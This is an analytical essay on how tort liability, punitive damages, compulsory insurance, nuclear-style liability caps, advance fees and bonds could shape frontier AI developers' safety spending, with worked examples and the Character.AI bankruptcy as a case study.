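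A developer might also add a filter that halves the chance of a near miss without changing the chance of a catastrophe. If the developer could pay any award, it would gain almost nothing, because CT would halve and the punitive damages would double. But this developer can't pay more than $5 billion, so with the comprehensive regime the filter cuts its expected payment for near misses from $196 million to $100 million. A filter that stopped seven near misses in eight would let it drop back to the advanced regime.

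Weil replies that courts should give heavy weight to the elasticity. If a developer can prevent an injury without reducing the larger risk, the elasticity is low, and victims of that injury should receive little. This helps when a system causes several kinds of harm, as in the clinical trial, but not when it causes only one, because EP then equals EA and the two cancel out.

### Juries, lawyers and the Constitution

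N is the hardest number to find. Weil suggests that evaluators test a model for each route to catastrophe, estimating the chance that it is capable of taking that route and the chance that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a lower bound, since the evaluators may have missed some routes. A jury would then choose an estimate that a reasonable person could have reached when the developer trained or released the model. The jury would have to disregard the near miss when estimating the probability, because the developer didn't know about it at the time.

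Reasonable people could disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. In the example, a jury that put it at 0.1 percent would award about $4.9 billion. At 0.01 percent the award would be about $490 million, and at 1 percent it would be about $49 billion. Errors in both directions might cancel out for a developer that could pay every award, but the developer in the example can't pay the largest, so the errors leave it with too weak an incentive. Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that the standard multiplier theory overlooks this kind of problem, and that the trouble with punitive damages is the occasional unpredictable award that causes financial distress.

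Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections to Weil's plan. Injuries that reliably accompany uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and courts would be inconsistent in estimating how closely the two are connected. Developers would also learn little from the resulting awards about which precautions to take, so they might find it less risky to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

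The figures support the last objection. Lawyers would have to cut the $4.9 billion award by about 84 percent before the developer would abandon the comprehensive regime, but they could do that by persuading the jury to believe the expert who put the risk at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Weil's evaluations would leave less room for argument only if independent evaluators broadly agreed.

The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. The award in our example is 195 times the compensation. Courts tolerate higher ratios when the injury is small. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld awards of $5,000 in compensation and $186,000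 in punitive damages to each of the motel guests bitten by bedbugs. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court forbade juries to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's punitive damages concern harm that hasn't happened to anybody.

*Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* describes the Supreme Court as having all but rejected deterrence as a rationale for punitive damages in favor of retribution, though states keep some freedom to define their purpose. Weil would also drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he calls his reforms feasible but says that courts or legislatures would have to act. A statute would be safer because it would at least warn developers in advance, but it still couldn't override the constitutional limits.

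### How compulsory insurance would work

Besides punitive damages, Weil's framework includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave that February.

Under an insurance mandate, a developer can't train or release a model until an insurer has agreed to cover a specified amount of harm. The insurer estimates the risk and charges a premium, so the developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe even if none occurs. If the insurer can tell how careful the developer is, it can offer a lower premium in return for better precautions. It can also inspect the developer, refuse cover, or raise the premium at renewal.

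At a fair price, $20 billion of insurance for the developer in our example would cost $200 million with the basic regime, $100 million with the advanced regime and $20 million with the comprehensive one. The next table adds the cost of the precautions and the developer's own $5 billion at risk, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | No insurance | $2 billion of cover | $20 billion of cover | $40 billion of cover |
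|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 140 | 500 | 900 |
| Basic | **60** | **80** | 260 | 460 |
| Advanced | 75 | 85 | **175** | 275 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 207 | 225 | **245** |

Requiring $2 billion of cover wouldn't change the developer's choice. Requiring $20 billion would lead it to adopt the advanced regime, but it would adopt the comprehensive regime only if required to carry at least $32.5 billion. Trout, whose December 2025 paper is the most detailed study of insurance for frontier AI, thinks insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company. So premiums alone wouldn't lead this developer to take the best level of care.

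Insurers would have little reason to refuse coverage to a developer that lacks the comprehensive regime. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs $150 million but lowers the insurer's expected payout by only $80 million, because the policy covers harm only up to $20 billion.

Premiums also affect care only if the insurer can observe it. If every developer paid the same price, ours would pay the premium and return to the basic regime, since only its own $5 billion would then depend on its precautions. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard. Inspections can therefore benefit both the insurer and the developer. A developer that can prove it has moved from the basic to the advanced regime spends $40 million more on safety and saves $100 million in premiums.

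Nuclear insurance offers a working model for charging developers before a catastrophe. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect and rate power plants, and it charges more to insure plants with poor ratings. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports. The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

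Insurers have done worse with dangers they hadn't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, ordinary commercial policies in the United States usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of the same amount of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price risks they know about but not those they haven't imagined. AI catastrophes are now among the known risks, at least in outline, though a particular disaster might still surprise everyone.

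### What insurers will cover now

Developers' and their customers' existing insurance probably covers most small AI accidents. Brokers told Trout they generally expected existing policies to pay for problems such as false information and copyright violations. But few of those policies mention AI, and insurers have begun to exclude it. In November 2025, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for US insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

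At the same time, some insurers are selling AI cover. *Acting with AI (2026)* cites new liability products from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. Explicit exclusions and separate AI policies make it clearer who is insured than policies that don't mention AI, but they don't provide cover for a catastrophe. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim.

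*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk (2026)* condenses the traditional tests of an insurable risk to six, including randomness, a bounded maximum loss and a premium that both sides can accept. Frontier AI does poorly on the last two of these. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with at most about 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $1 billion.

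Legal uncertainty makes this worse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* describes the American liability insurance crisis of the 1980s, when uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care centers and towns unable to afford or even find insurance. Weil's punitive damages could have a similar effect if insurers had to cover them, because nobody could predict the awards.

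### When insurance fails

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer, based on the record of cyber insurance. As Trout describes their argument, cyber insurers set premiums mainly by a company's size and industry because they can't easily judge its defenses. Insurers have also hired lawyers who kept damaging information about security failures from coming out, which reduced policyholders' liability but increased the risk of harm.

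Trout accepts much of this. He calls legal maneuvering the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and he favors strict liability partly because it leaves less to argue about. But he replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity. Both replies are reasonable, but the second concedes a lot, because a premium based on size encourages a developer to release fewer models without encouraging it to make any of them safer.

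Competition among insurers can help, but insurers entering a new market may set low prices to win customers and gather data on losses, and any insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. Trout therefore expects little from a mandate that covers many companies for about $100 million each and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. He would require only a few frontier developers to insure, for $2 billion or more each, against named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude. He would also forbid them to use captives, insurance companies owned by the firm they insure. Otherwise the largest developers would in effect insure themselves, and no outsider would have a reason to question their optimism.

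Since no ordinary insurer would sell such a policy, he suggests that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. A mutual's members pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to watch the rest, and they could lend the mutual engineers who understand the technology. They could also agree to be lenient with one another, which is a greater danger among five competing companies than among dozens of electric utilities that seldom compete.

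Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, though he says it didn't fund the research. His argument depends more on developers' overconfidence and competition than on their limited assets. He thinks the richest developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, but that their managers still give too little thought to rare disasters. If he is right, even $2 billion of cover could improve safety, because someone whose job is to think about catastrophes would have to approve the policy. The table can't show that effect because it is based on the assumption that the developer already knows the risk.

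### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channels liability to the plant's operator, whose insurance pays no matter who made the mistake. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether to blame the utility, the builder or a parts supplier, and insurers know they won't pay for the same accident under several policies.

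Compensation for a nuclear accident in the United States comes in three tiers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* puts the first at about $500 million, from ordinary insurers, and the second at about $13 billion, from the nuclear industry collectively. The government is the third. Operators pay the second tier only after an accident, and all of them, including the one responsible, owe the same amount per reactor, roughly $140 million for each of the country's more than 90 reactors. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* notes that the industry's liability is capped at the amount of its insurance. If the damage is greater, the Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to consider further compensation.

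Applied to AI, the cap would make the richest developers less careful. Suppose five frontier developers share the same two tiers and owe nothing more. After a catastrophe, the responsible developer pays a fifth of the $13 billion, or $2.6 billion. Even if its premium for the first tier fully reflects its precautions, it will buy only the basic regime. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer with $100 billion would buy the comprehensive regime.

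Sharing the second tier corrects part of this. No developer would adopt the advanced regime alone, but if all five adopt it together, each spends another $40 million and saves about $67 million, mostly because its rivals are less likely to cause a catastrophe that it must help pay for. Nuclear operators have an organization for this kind of cooperation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts a case in which a utility's top executives ignored warnings and were removed after the institute passed those warnings on to the company's board and the regulator. Even with such cooperation, $13.5 billion isn't enough to make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for the group.

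Trout proposes strict, exclusive and capped liability for AI developers, with a much higher cap. He argues that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, is better than no cap. He adds that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would probably reduce activity without increasing care. This holds for the four regimes in our example, because the last one pays for itself once $37.5 billion is at stake. It would be wrong if the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe justified precautions costing billions more, because with liability capped at $200 billion, most of the benefit of those precautions would go to others and not to the developer.

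His plan would also cover incidents that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, so developers would be strictly liable for near misses. But lawyers would argue over which incidents qualify, because a catastrophe that an AI system nearly caused is harder to recognize than the releases of radiation that Price-Anderson covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)* expects similar disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes.

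### The state as insurer, and payments in advance

Governments tend to pay for disasters whether or not they have promised to. Trout argues that a government that will probably bail out an industry or its victims should charge for that protection beforehand. The nuclear program charged a crude fee, a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

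Trout proposes that every developer above a computing threshold pay the government a fee for each training run, equal to the expected harm that no insurer would cover. Our developer would pay $1.95 billion with the basic regime and $195 million with the comprehensive one, so it would buy the comprehensive one. The fee works even if near misses never occur. It also applies to human extinction, after which no insurer could pay and nobody could collect. Trout acknowledges that in such cases the program is really a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others.

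The government would still have to know the probabilities. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of experts put a risk at 1 in 100 when the group had expected only 10 percent to do so, those experts receive a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as most others do. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would keep them a small minority of those surveyed, and the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee.

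The method can reward experts for honest guesses, but it can't give them knowledge that nobody has. Trout says it needs more testing. In his sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on that estimate, a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one using the same computing power, which is Trout's complaint about the nuclear fees. The survey would have to cover each company's precautions, which outside experts may know little about.

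The fees could pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favors projects with many backers, which rewards research that several companies would find useful. Under the usual formula, a project that receives $1 million from each of five developers gets $25 million in total, while one that receives $5 million from a single developer gets no match.

A bond is another way to collect in advance. The developer deposits money before releasing a model and gets it back if no catastrophe happens within a set period. This keeps the money available for victims, but the developer still can't deposit more than it has. Our developer could deposit at most $5 billion, so it would still buy only the basic regime. At 5 percent interest, the deposit would cost it $250 million a year, more than the $195 million fee that would have led it to buy the comprehensive regime. A bond is more useful if the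 state can keep part of it when inspectors find a missing precaution, because the state already holds the money for the fine.

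## How can developers avoid liability or pass it to others?

A developer that expects to owe damages can make its models safer, or it can use contracts, corporate structures or new legislation to shift the loss to someone else. The more it expects to owe, the more it will spend on shifting the loss. Harm-based liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to look for ways to avoid paying than a $1 million fine does.

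### Contract terms

AI developers cap what their customers can claim. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms had the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. Its commercial terms set the limit at a year's fees.

Developers also ask for indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's damages and legal costs. OpenAI's terms required business users to "indemnify and hold harmless" the company against third-party claims arising from their use of its services. Meta's license for its Llama 3 models included a similar requirement for users.

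Some indemnities favor the customer. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have promised to defend many of their business customers against copyright claims. Developers will evidently keep a risk when that helps them sell. A customer can't tell whether a developer obtained its training data lawfully, and might not buy without an indemnity.

Suppose a travel agency pays a developer $500,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent malfunctions and costs the agency's customers $20 million. If the customers sue the agency and win, the agency can recover at most $500,000 from the developer if their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the customers sue the developer instead, the developer can demand the money back from the agency if the contract includes an indemnity. Many US courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own carelessness only if the contract clearly says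 it covers that, but a developer's lawyers can include that wording.

These terms bind only the parties who agreed to them, so the people whose computers the worm destroyed could still sue the developer for the full $400 million, despite any cap. An indemnity is also worth only what the deployer can pay. An agency with $50 million in assets could cover an eighth of the worm's damage and almost none of a $200 billion catastrophe. Contracts therefore shift ordinary losses much better than catastrophic ones.

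Statutory damages make another contract term, the class-action waiver, attractive to companies. In *Concepcion*, the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a state rule that had voided many such waivers. If a company wrongly records 2 million people and the statute sets damages at $1,000 per person, a class action could claim $2 billion. If a waiver makes those people bring their claims individually and only 100 do, the company owes at most $100,000. But users can't waive the state's right to seek a civil penalty.

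Several bills would restrict contract terms that shift or limit liability. SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted liability for violating it onto customers in exchange for access to a developer's products. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers from using contracts to waive rights under the bill or to limit liability "unreasonably," which leaves room for some caps. The ARCH Act would ban indemnities. None of these bills would stop developers from passing the cost of liability on to customers through higher prices.

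### Liability passed on in prices

Tsoy models a chatbot supplier and several competing travel agencies. In an appendix, the supplier and the agencies are all liable for accidents, and the supplier bargains with each agency over the fee and how much the agency spends on safety training.

If a regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the supplier, safety spending stays the same. Suppose each booking causes $2 of expected accident costs, which the agency pays. If a new law makes the supplier pay half, the supplier raises its fee by $1 per booking. Everyone's profits stay the same, and another dollar of safety training would still save the supplier and agencies combined the same amount.

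Making the two companies liable for harm that neither previously paid for can change how much they spend on safety. Tsoy divides accident costs into those that more safety training would reduce and those that would remain even with a perfectly trained model. Charging the companies for avoidable accidents makes training more valuable. But if they are also charged for unavoidable ones, each booking becomes more expensive, so they do less business and gain less from making the model safer.

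The incentive to invest depends on the accident cost that training can reduce, multiplied by the difference between the most any customer would pay for a booking and the costs that training can't reduce. In the next table, the most any customer would pay is $100.

| Liability | Costs training can't reduce | Accident costs training can reduce | Product | Effect on safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
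| Existing | $60 | $2.00 | 40 × 2 = 80 | |
| New, for half avoidable accidents | $61 | $3.00 | 39 × 3 = 117 | Rises |
| New, for mostly unavoidable accidents | $65 | $2.10 | 35 × 2.1 = 73.5 | Falls |

In this model, a fixed charge per booking, owed however safe the chatbot is, would lower safety spending, but a fixed sum per accident would raise it if training can prevent most accidents. A per-instance penalty can therefore encourage care if lawmakers apply it to something that happens less often when developers take more care.

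The finding that shifting liability changes nothing holds only if both companies can pay. If an agency has few assets, making the supplier liable adds liability, because victims can collect money the agency could not have paid. An indemnity can reduce liability if victims can sue only the poorer company. In a catastrophe, neither company may have enough to cover the harm.

### Thinly funded subsidiaries

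A developer can limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a separate company, because shareholders, including a parent company, normally lose only what they invested. Economists have studied this practice in the chemical industry, and the worked example illustrates how much it could be worth to an AI developer.

Under strict liability, a developer with $40 billion in assets buys the comprehensive regime, at an expected total cost of $240 million per release. If it moves the work to a subsidiary with $5 billion, the subsidiary buys only the basic regime and expects to spend $60 million. The reorganization saves $180 million per release and makes a catastrophe ten times as likely.

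Reorganizing saves less under negligence. It saves $140 million if courts require the comprehensive regime and nothing if they require only the advanced regime, because in that case the parent and the subsidiary would both comply. Ignoring the standard would become cheaper only if the parent left the subsidiary with less than $4 billion. The $2 billion fine in the earlier example would also stop working if the subsidiary had less than $2 billion.

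Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, usually after serious abuse of the corporate form. A parent also owes damages for its own carelessness, which could matter a great deal in AI because the parent would often train the model that the subsidiary runs. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard the boundaries between affiliated companies that had purposely and unreasonably arranged themselves to avoid liability. This rule would have been useful, though the meaning of "unreasonably" would have been disputed.

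### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the chatbot company in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

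The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites 404 Media's report of figures from the chief executive's court declaration. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits, so the case is weak evidence that liability destroys AI companies. It is better evidence that a defendant's money can be gone before most victims get to trial. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its founders, and much of that went to buying out investors.

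Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning auction bid for its platform was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash and that the company still faced private injury lawsuits and state investigations. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, so the terms could still change.

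Nobody yet knows how much the injured will recover. The two bids total about $45 million, excluding the non-cash part. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are generally paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and some wages and taxes. People with injury claims share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. If $30 million were left to cover $100 million of injury claims and $50 million of other unsecured debts, each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $10 million claim would get $2 million.

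The families may recover more from other defendants. Google joined the settlement in January, and Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings disclosed neither its terms nor any admission of liability. If Google promised to pay a share, it must still do so, while any unpaid promise from Character Technologies may have become an unsecured claim. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) also named the two founders as defendants. Bankruptcy ordinarily pauses private lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not those against others. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court refused to let a bankruptcy plan extinguish victims' claims against third parties without the victims' consent. Any liability insurance Character Technologies bought could also pay some claims.

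The buyer is trying to avoid inheriting these claims. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company announced that it would sell its assets free and clear of all liens, claims and interests, as far as the law permits. Morgan Lewis (2026) calls such sales one of the most common tools for restructuring a company. The contract the buyer signed in November, when the price was still $10 million, goes further. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes.

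Such an order would probably hold up against most existing claimants. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let the buyer of the airline TWA take its assets free of employees' discrimination claims. But another appeals court ruled in 2016 that a similar order couldn't block claims over General Motors' faulty ignition switches, because the company had known about the defect and hadn't properly notified the affected drivers. A family that has not yet connected a child's injury to a chatbot might make the same argument. The GM ruling also gives buyers a reason to insist that a failing company disclose known dangers.

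Making the buyer inherit the claims wouldn't necessarily help victims as a group. If a buyer values the platform at $32 million and expects to inherit $25 million of claims, it will bid about $7 million. The victims could then sue the buyer, but the other creditors would have much less to share. An order that frees the buyer from the claims mainly changes how the creditors divide the money, and isn't the reason there is so little of it.

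The new owner will be responsible for what the chatbots do under its control. But *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, is a new company owned by the investment fund Octave Fund I. Unless the fund gives it more money or insurance, future victims may again be suing a company that owns little besides the chatbot. Its contract, Rijo notes, contains no promises about safety or privacy after closing, although the company says the accounts of users under 18 won't transfer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must address child safety and age checks. If the court imposed such conditions, they would protect the remaining users more than the old claims could.

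### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Legislators can remove liability altogether. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offers developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, the developer must publish the product's model specification and a model card describing how it trained and evaluated the product, and must tell professionals about known limitations. The developer can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

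According to the findings in the US Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), the reasons are that uncertainty about liability slows the adoption of useful products, and that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools, which they can't do if developers keep the details secret. This argument is sensible for ordinary errors, because a hospital that is liable for an AI product's mistakes will pay more for a product that makes fewer, if it can identify that product from the published documents. But the patient doesn't choose the product or how much the hospital spends on it.

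The bill requires, among other things, that a model card be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," so developers can disclose little if they all test little. The bill's immunity doesn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct. It also wouldn't cover most catastrophes, because they wouldn't come from a professional's work for a client.

SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI reportedly supported it as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology widely available, and as a step toward consistent national standards.

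SB 3444 would remove liability at about the same point where the ARCH Act would make it strict. If a developer in the worked example could obtain immunity with a $200,000 report, it would have no financial reason to buy even the basic regime. The only obstacle to immunity would be the recklessness exception. A jury might see a developer as reckless if it published an estimate of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and released the model anyway, but not if its published estimate was much lower. The immunity would therefore reward optimistic reports, which would undermine the purpose of a disclosure law.

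Legislators could improve the bargain by requiring more than documents, granting protection from liability only to developers that pass an independent audit and carry insurance. They could also cap liability at a high amount, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators, so that developers still pay for a large part of any harm.

### Federal override of state law

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. The RISE Act would preempt any state claim that its immunity covers, but not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. In 2025, the House passed a much broader measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

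Supporters of a federal override argue that AI products cross state lines and that companies can't sensibly comply with fifty sets of rules. Without an override, the strictest state may decide what everyone can buy, and a small company can't afford a legal team for each state. These are good reasons for a single national reporting format, but weaker reasons to abolish negligence claims, which every state already allows over other products that cross its borders.

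The effect of a federal override depends on which state laws it covers. A ban on state AI statutes could end the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act while leaving ordinary negligence law in place. An override of state damages claims would remove harm-based liability but could leave the fines. A developer worried about liability for a catastrophe would gain far more from an override of damages claims, because the fines are at most a few million dollars. Since most US injury law is state law, a federal statute that blocked state claims without creating a federal one would leave many victims with no claim for damages.

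### The incentive not to investigate

A developer can also reduce its expected liability by knowing less about its models' flaws. Suppose a new model has a one-in-ten chance of having a dangerous flaw, and a flawed model has a 5 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing it costs $10 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, releasing the model untested would cost it $5 million on average. Testing the model and fixing any flaw would cost $2 million on average, so the developer would run the test.

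Now suppose that victims win only one case in five unless they can show the jury an internal test result. Skipping the test then costs the developer $1 million on average, half the price of testing, so it skips the test and leaves the public $3 million worse off. If it had run the test and found the flaw, ignoring the flaw would have brought an expected liability of $50 million, so it would have paid for the repair. The developer therefore has a financial reason not to look for a flaw that it would repair if it found one.

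Ramakrishnan regards this as a basic defect of liability and argues that neither courts nor legislators can adequately correct it by adjusting the liability rules. The problem is probably worst under negligence, where a record of a known danger can prove carelessness. Strict liability makes that evidence less important, although a test result can still help prove what caused the harm.

Ramakrishnan may be a little too pessimistic about dangers that everyone recognizes. The developer in the example would run the test if courts treated skipping it as careless and victims won more than two cases in five. But a court can fault a company only for omitting a test that a reasonable developer would have thought of, so his argument seems right for dangers that nobody has described yet.

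A fixed penalty for skipping a test, by contrast, encourages developers to look for problems. In the example, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough if inspectors always noticed a skipped test. A small fine can be effective here because it only has to exceed the cost of the test. SB 53 creates only part of this incentive, because it doesn't prescribe particular tests, and a developer can truthfully report that a shallow assessment found nothing.

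Developers can avoid some disclosure duties by not looking for failures. Under the RISE Act, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it "discovers" a new and material failure mode, so this duty doesn't apply if the developer finds none. Reporting duties can also give victims more evidence, so a developer that obeys them may increase its own liability.

Protected reporting could reduce this conflict. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially to NASA. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar law for AI could keep a near-miss report out of court while still letting victims demand the underlying logs and question the engineers.

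Protecting test results from use in court isn't enough by itself. If no jury could see the test result in the example, victims would win one case in five whether or not the developer ran the test, and skipping it would still be cheaper. A developer that found the flaw would expect to owe only $10 million if it didn't repair it, which is no more than the repair would cost. Legislators would therefore also need to require the test and to withdraw the protection from a developer that leaves a known flaw unrepaired. The outside checks that Ramakrishnan favors would avoid the problem, because the developer, which has to pay if a flaw is found, would no longer decide whether to test.

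### Internal use, open release and other countries

A developer can avoid some rules by changing where and how people use its models. Product liability doesn't cover internal use, so it gives a developer a reason to keep a dangerous model for its own work. Negligence law and the ARCH Act don't create this incentive because they cover internal use too. A law that applies only at release could also delay the first outside scrutiny of a model already in use inside the company.

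Publishing a model's weights makes harm harder to trace to the developer, but the developer is also unlikely to collect an indemnity from an anonymous person who downloaded the model. Tsoy's analysis also suggests that total safety investment is generally lower when businesses use an open model instead of a supplier's, because each business protects only itself and no supplier pays for training that makes all of them safer at once.

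National borders protect foreign developers most when a local company provides the product that causes the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is the clearer defendant, though it may be much poorer than the American developer, whose responsibility is unsettled. The same paper describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts could hear it and which law would apply.

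Moving the laboratory abroad gives less protection from liability to a developer that sells directly to Americans or Europeans, because courts can often act against its local business and seize its local assets. The EU can fine a provider that puts a model on the European market even if it trained the model elsewhere. Fines and damages awards are much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its weights and owns nothing in the victim's country. Governments can still regulate the local companies that use or host such a model, but those companies can't undo the choices its developer made in training.

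## What happened when other dangerous industries faced these rules?

An economic model can show that a company would gain by shifting its liability to someone else, but not how many companies will do so. To find out, economists have studied chemical plants, oil producers and gas stations in places where the rules on liability, insurance or fines changed.

### Small firms in dangerous work

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards whose harm takes years to appear, such as a chemical that makes workers ill long after they breathe it in. When very large claims are decades away, a company has a strong reason to escape them and plenty of time to do so. It can hand the dangerous task to a small separate firm, which pays out its profits as it earns them and may no longer exist when the workers fall ill.

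The economists Ringleb and Wiggins tested this idea in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* by analyzing how many small firms entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. They link the new rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. The main weakness is that the data don't show why firms entered. A small firm may have started handling chemicals because it saw a market, not because a large company wanted to get rid of the work.

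If dangerous work moves to firms that can't pay for accidents, those firms should have more accidents where liability is stricter. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested this using records of unintended toxic releases. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and many states have their own versions, only some of which impose strict liability. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases. But smaller firms were associated with more releases in strict-liability states, perhaps because they had specialized in risky work.

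The overall benefit depends on a statistical correction. A state with many spills may adopt strict liability because of them, and a simple comparison would then make the law look harmful. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001), a working paper on the same question, reported that strict liability reduced releases, provided the model accounted for this reverse influence. The evidence for the benefit is therefore only as strong as the assumptions behind that correction. The results also varied by chemical. In an analysis of state spill records, small firms under strict liability had a disproportionate share of the spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but the liability rule did not help explain spills of halogenated solvents.

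### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

Cleaning up a site on the federal priority list costs $43 million on average, and the largest bills are in the billions. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

If a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent. Superfund makes the "owners or operators" of a site liable, and until 1998 federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others required the kind of abuse that lets a court pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent is now liable as an operator only if it ran the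 polluting plant itself, and appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget don't count as running the plant.

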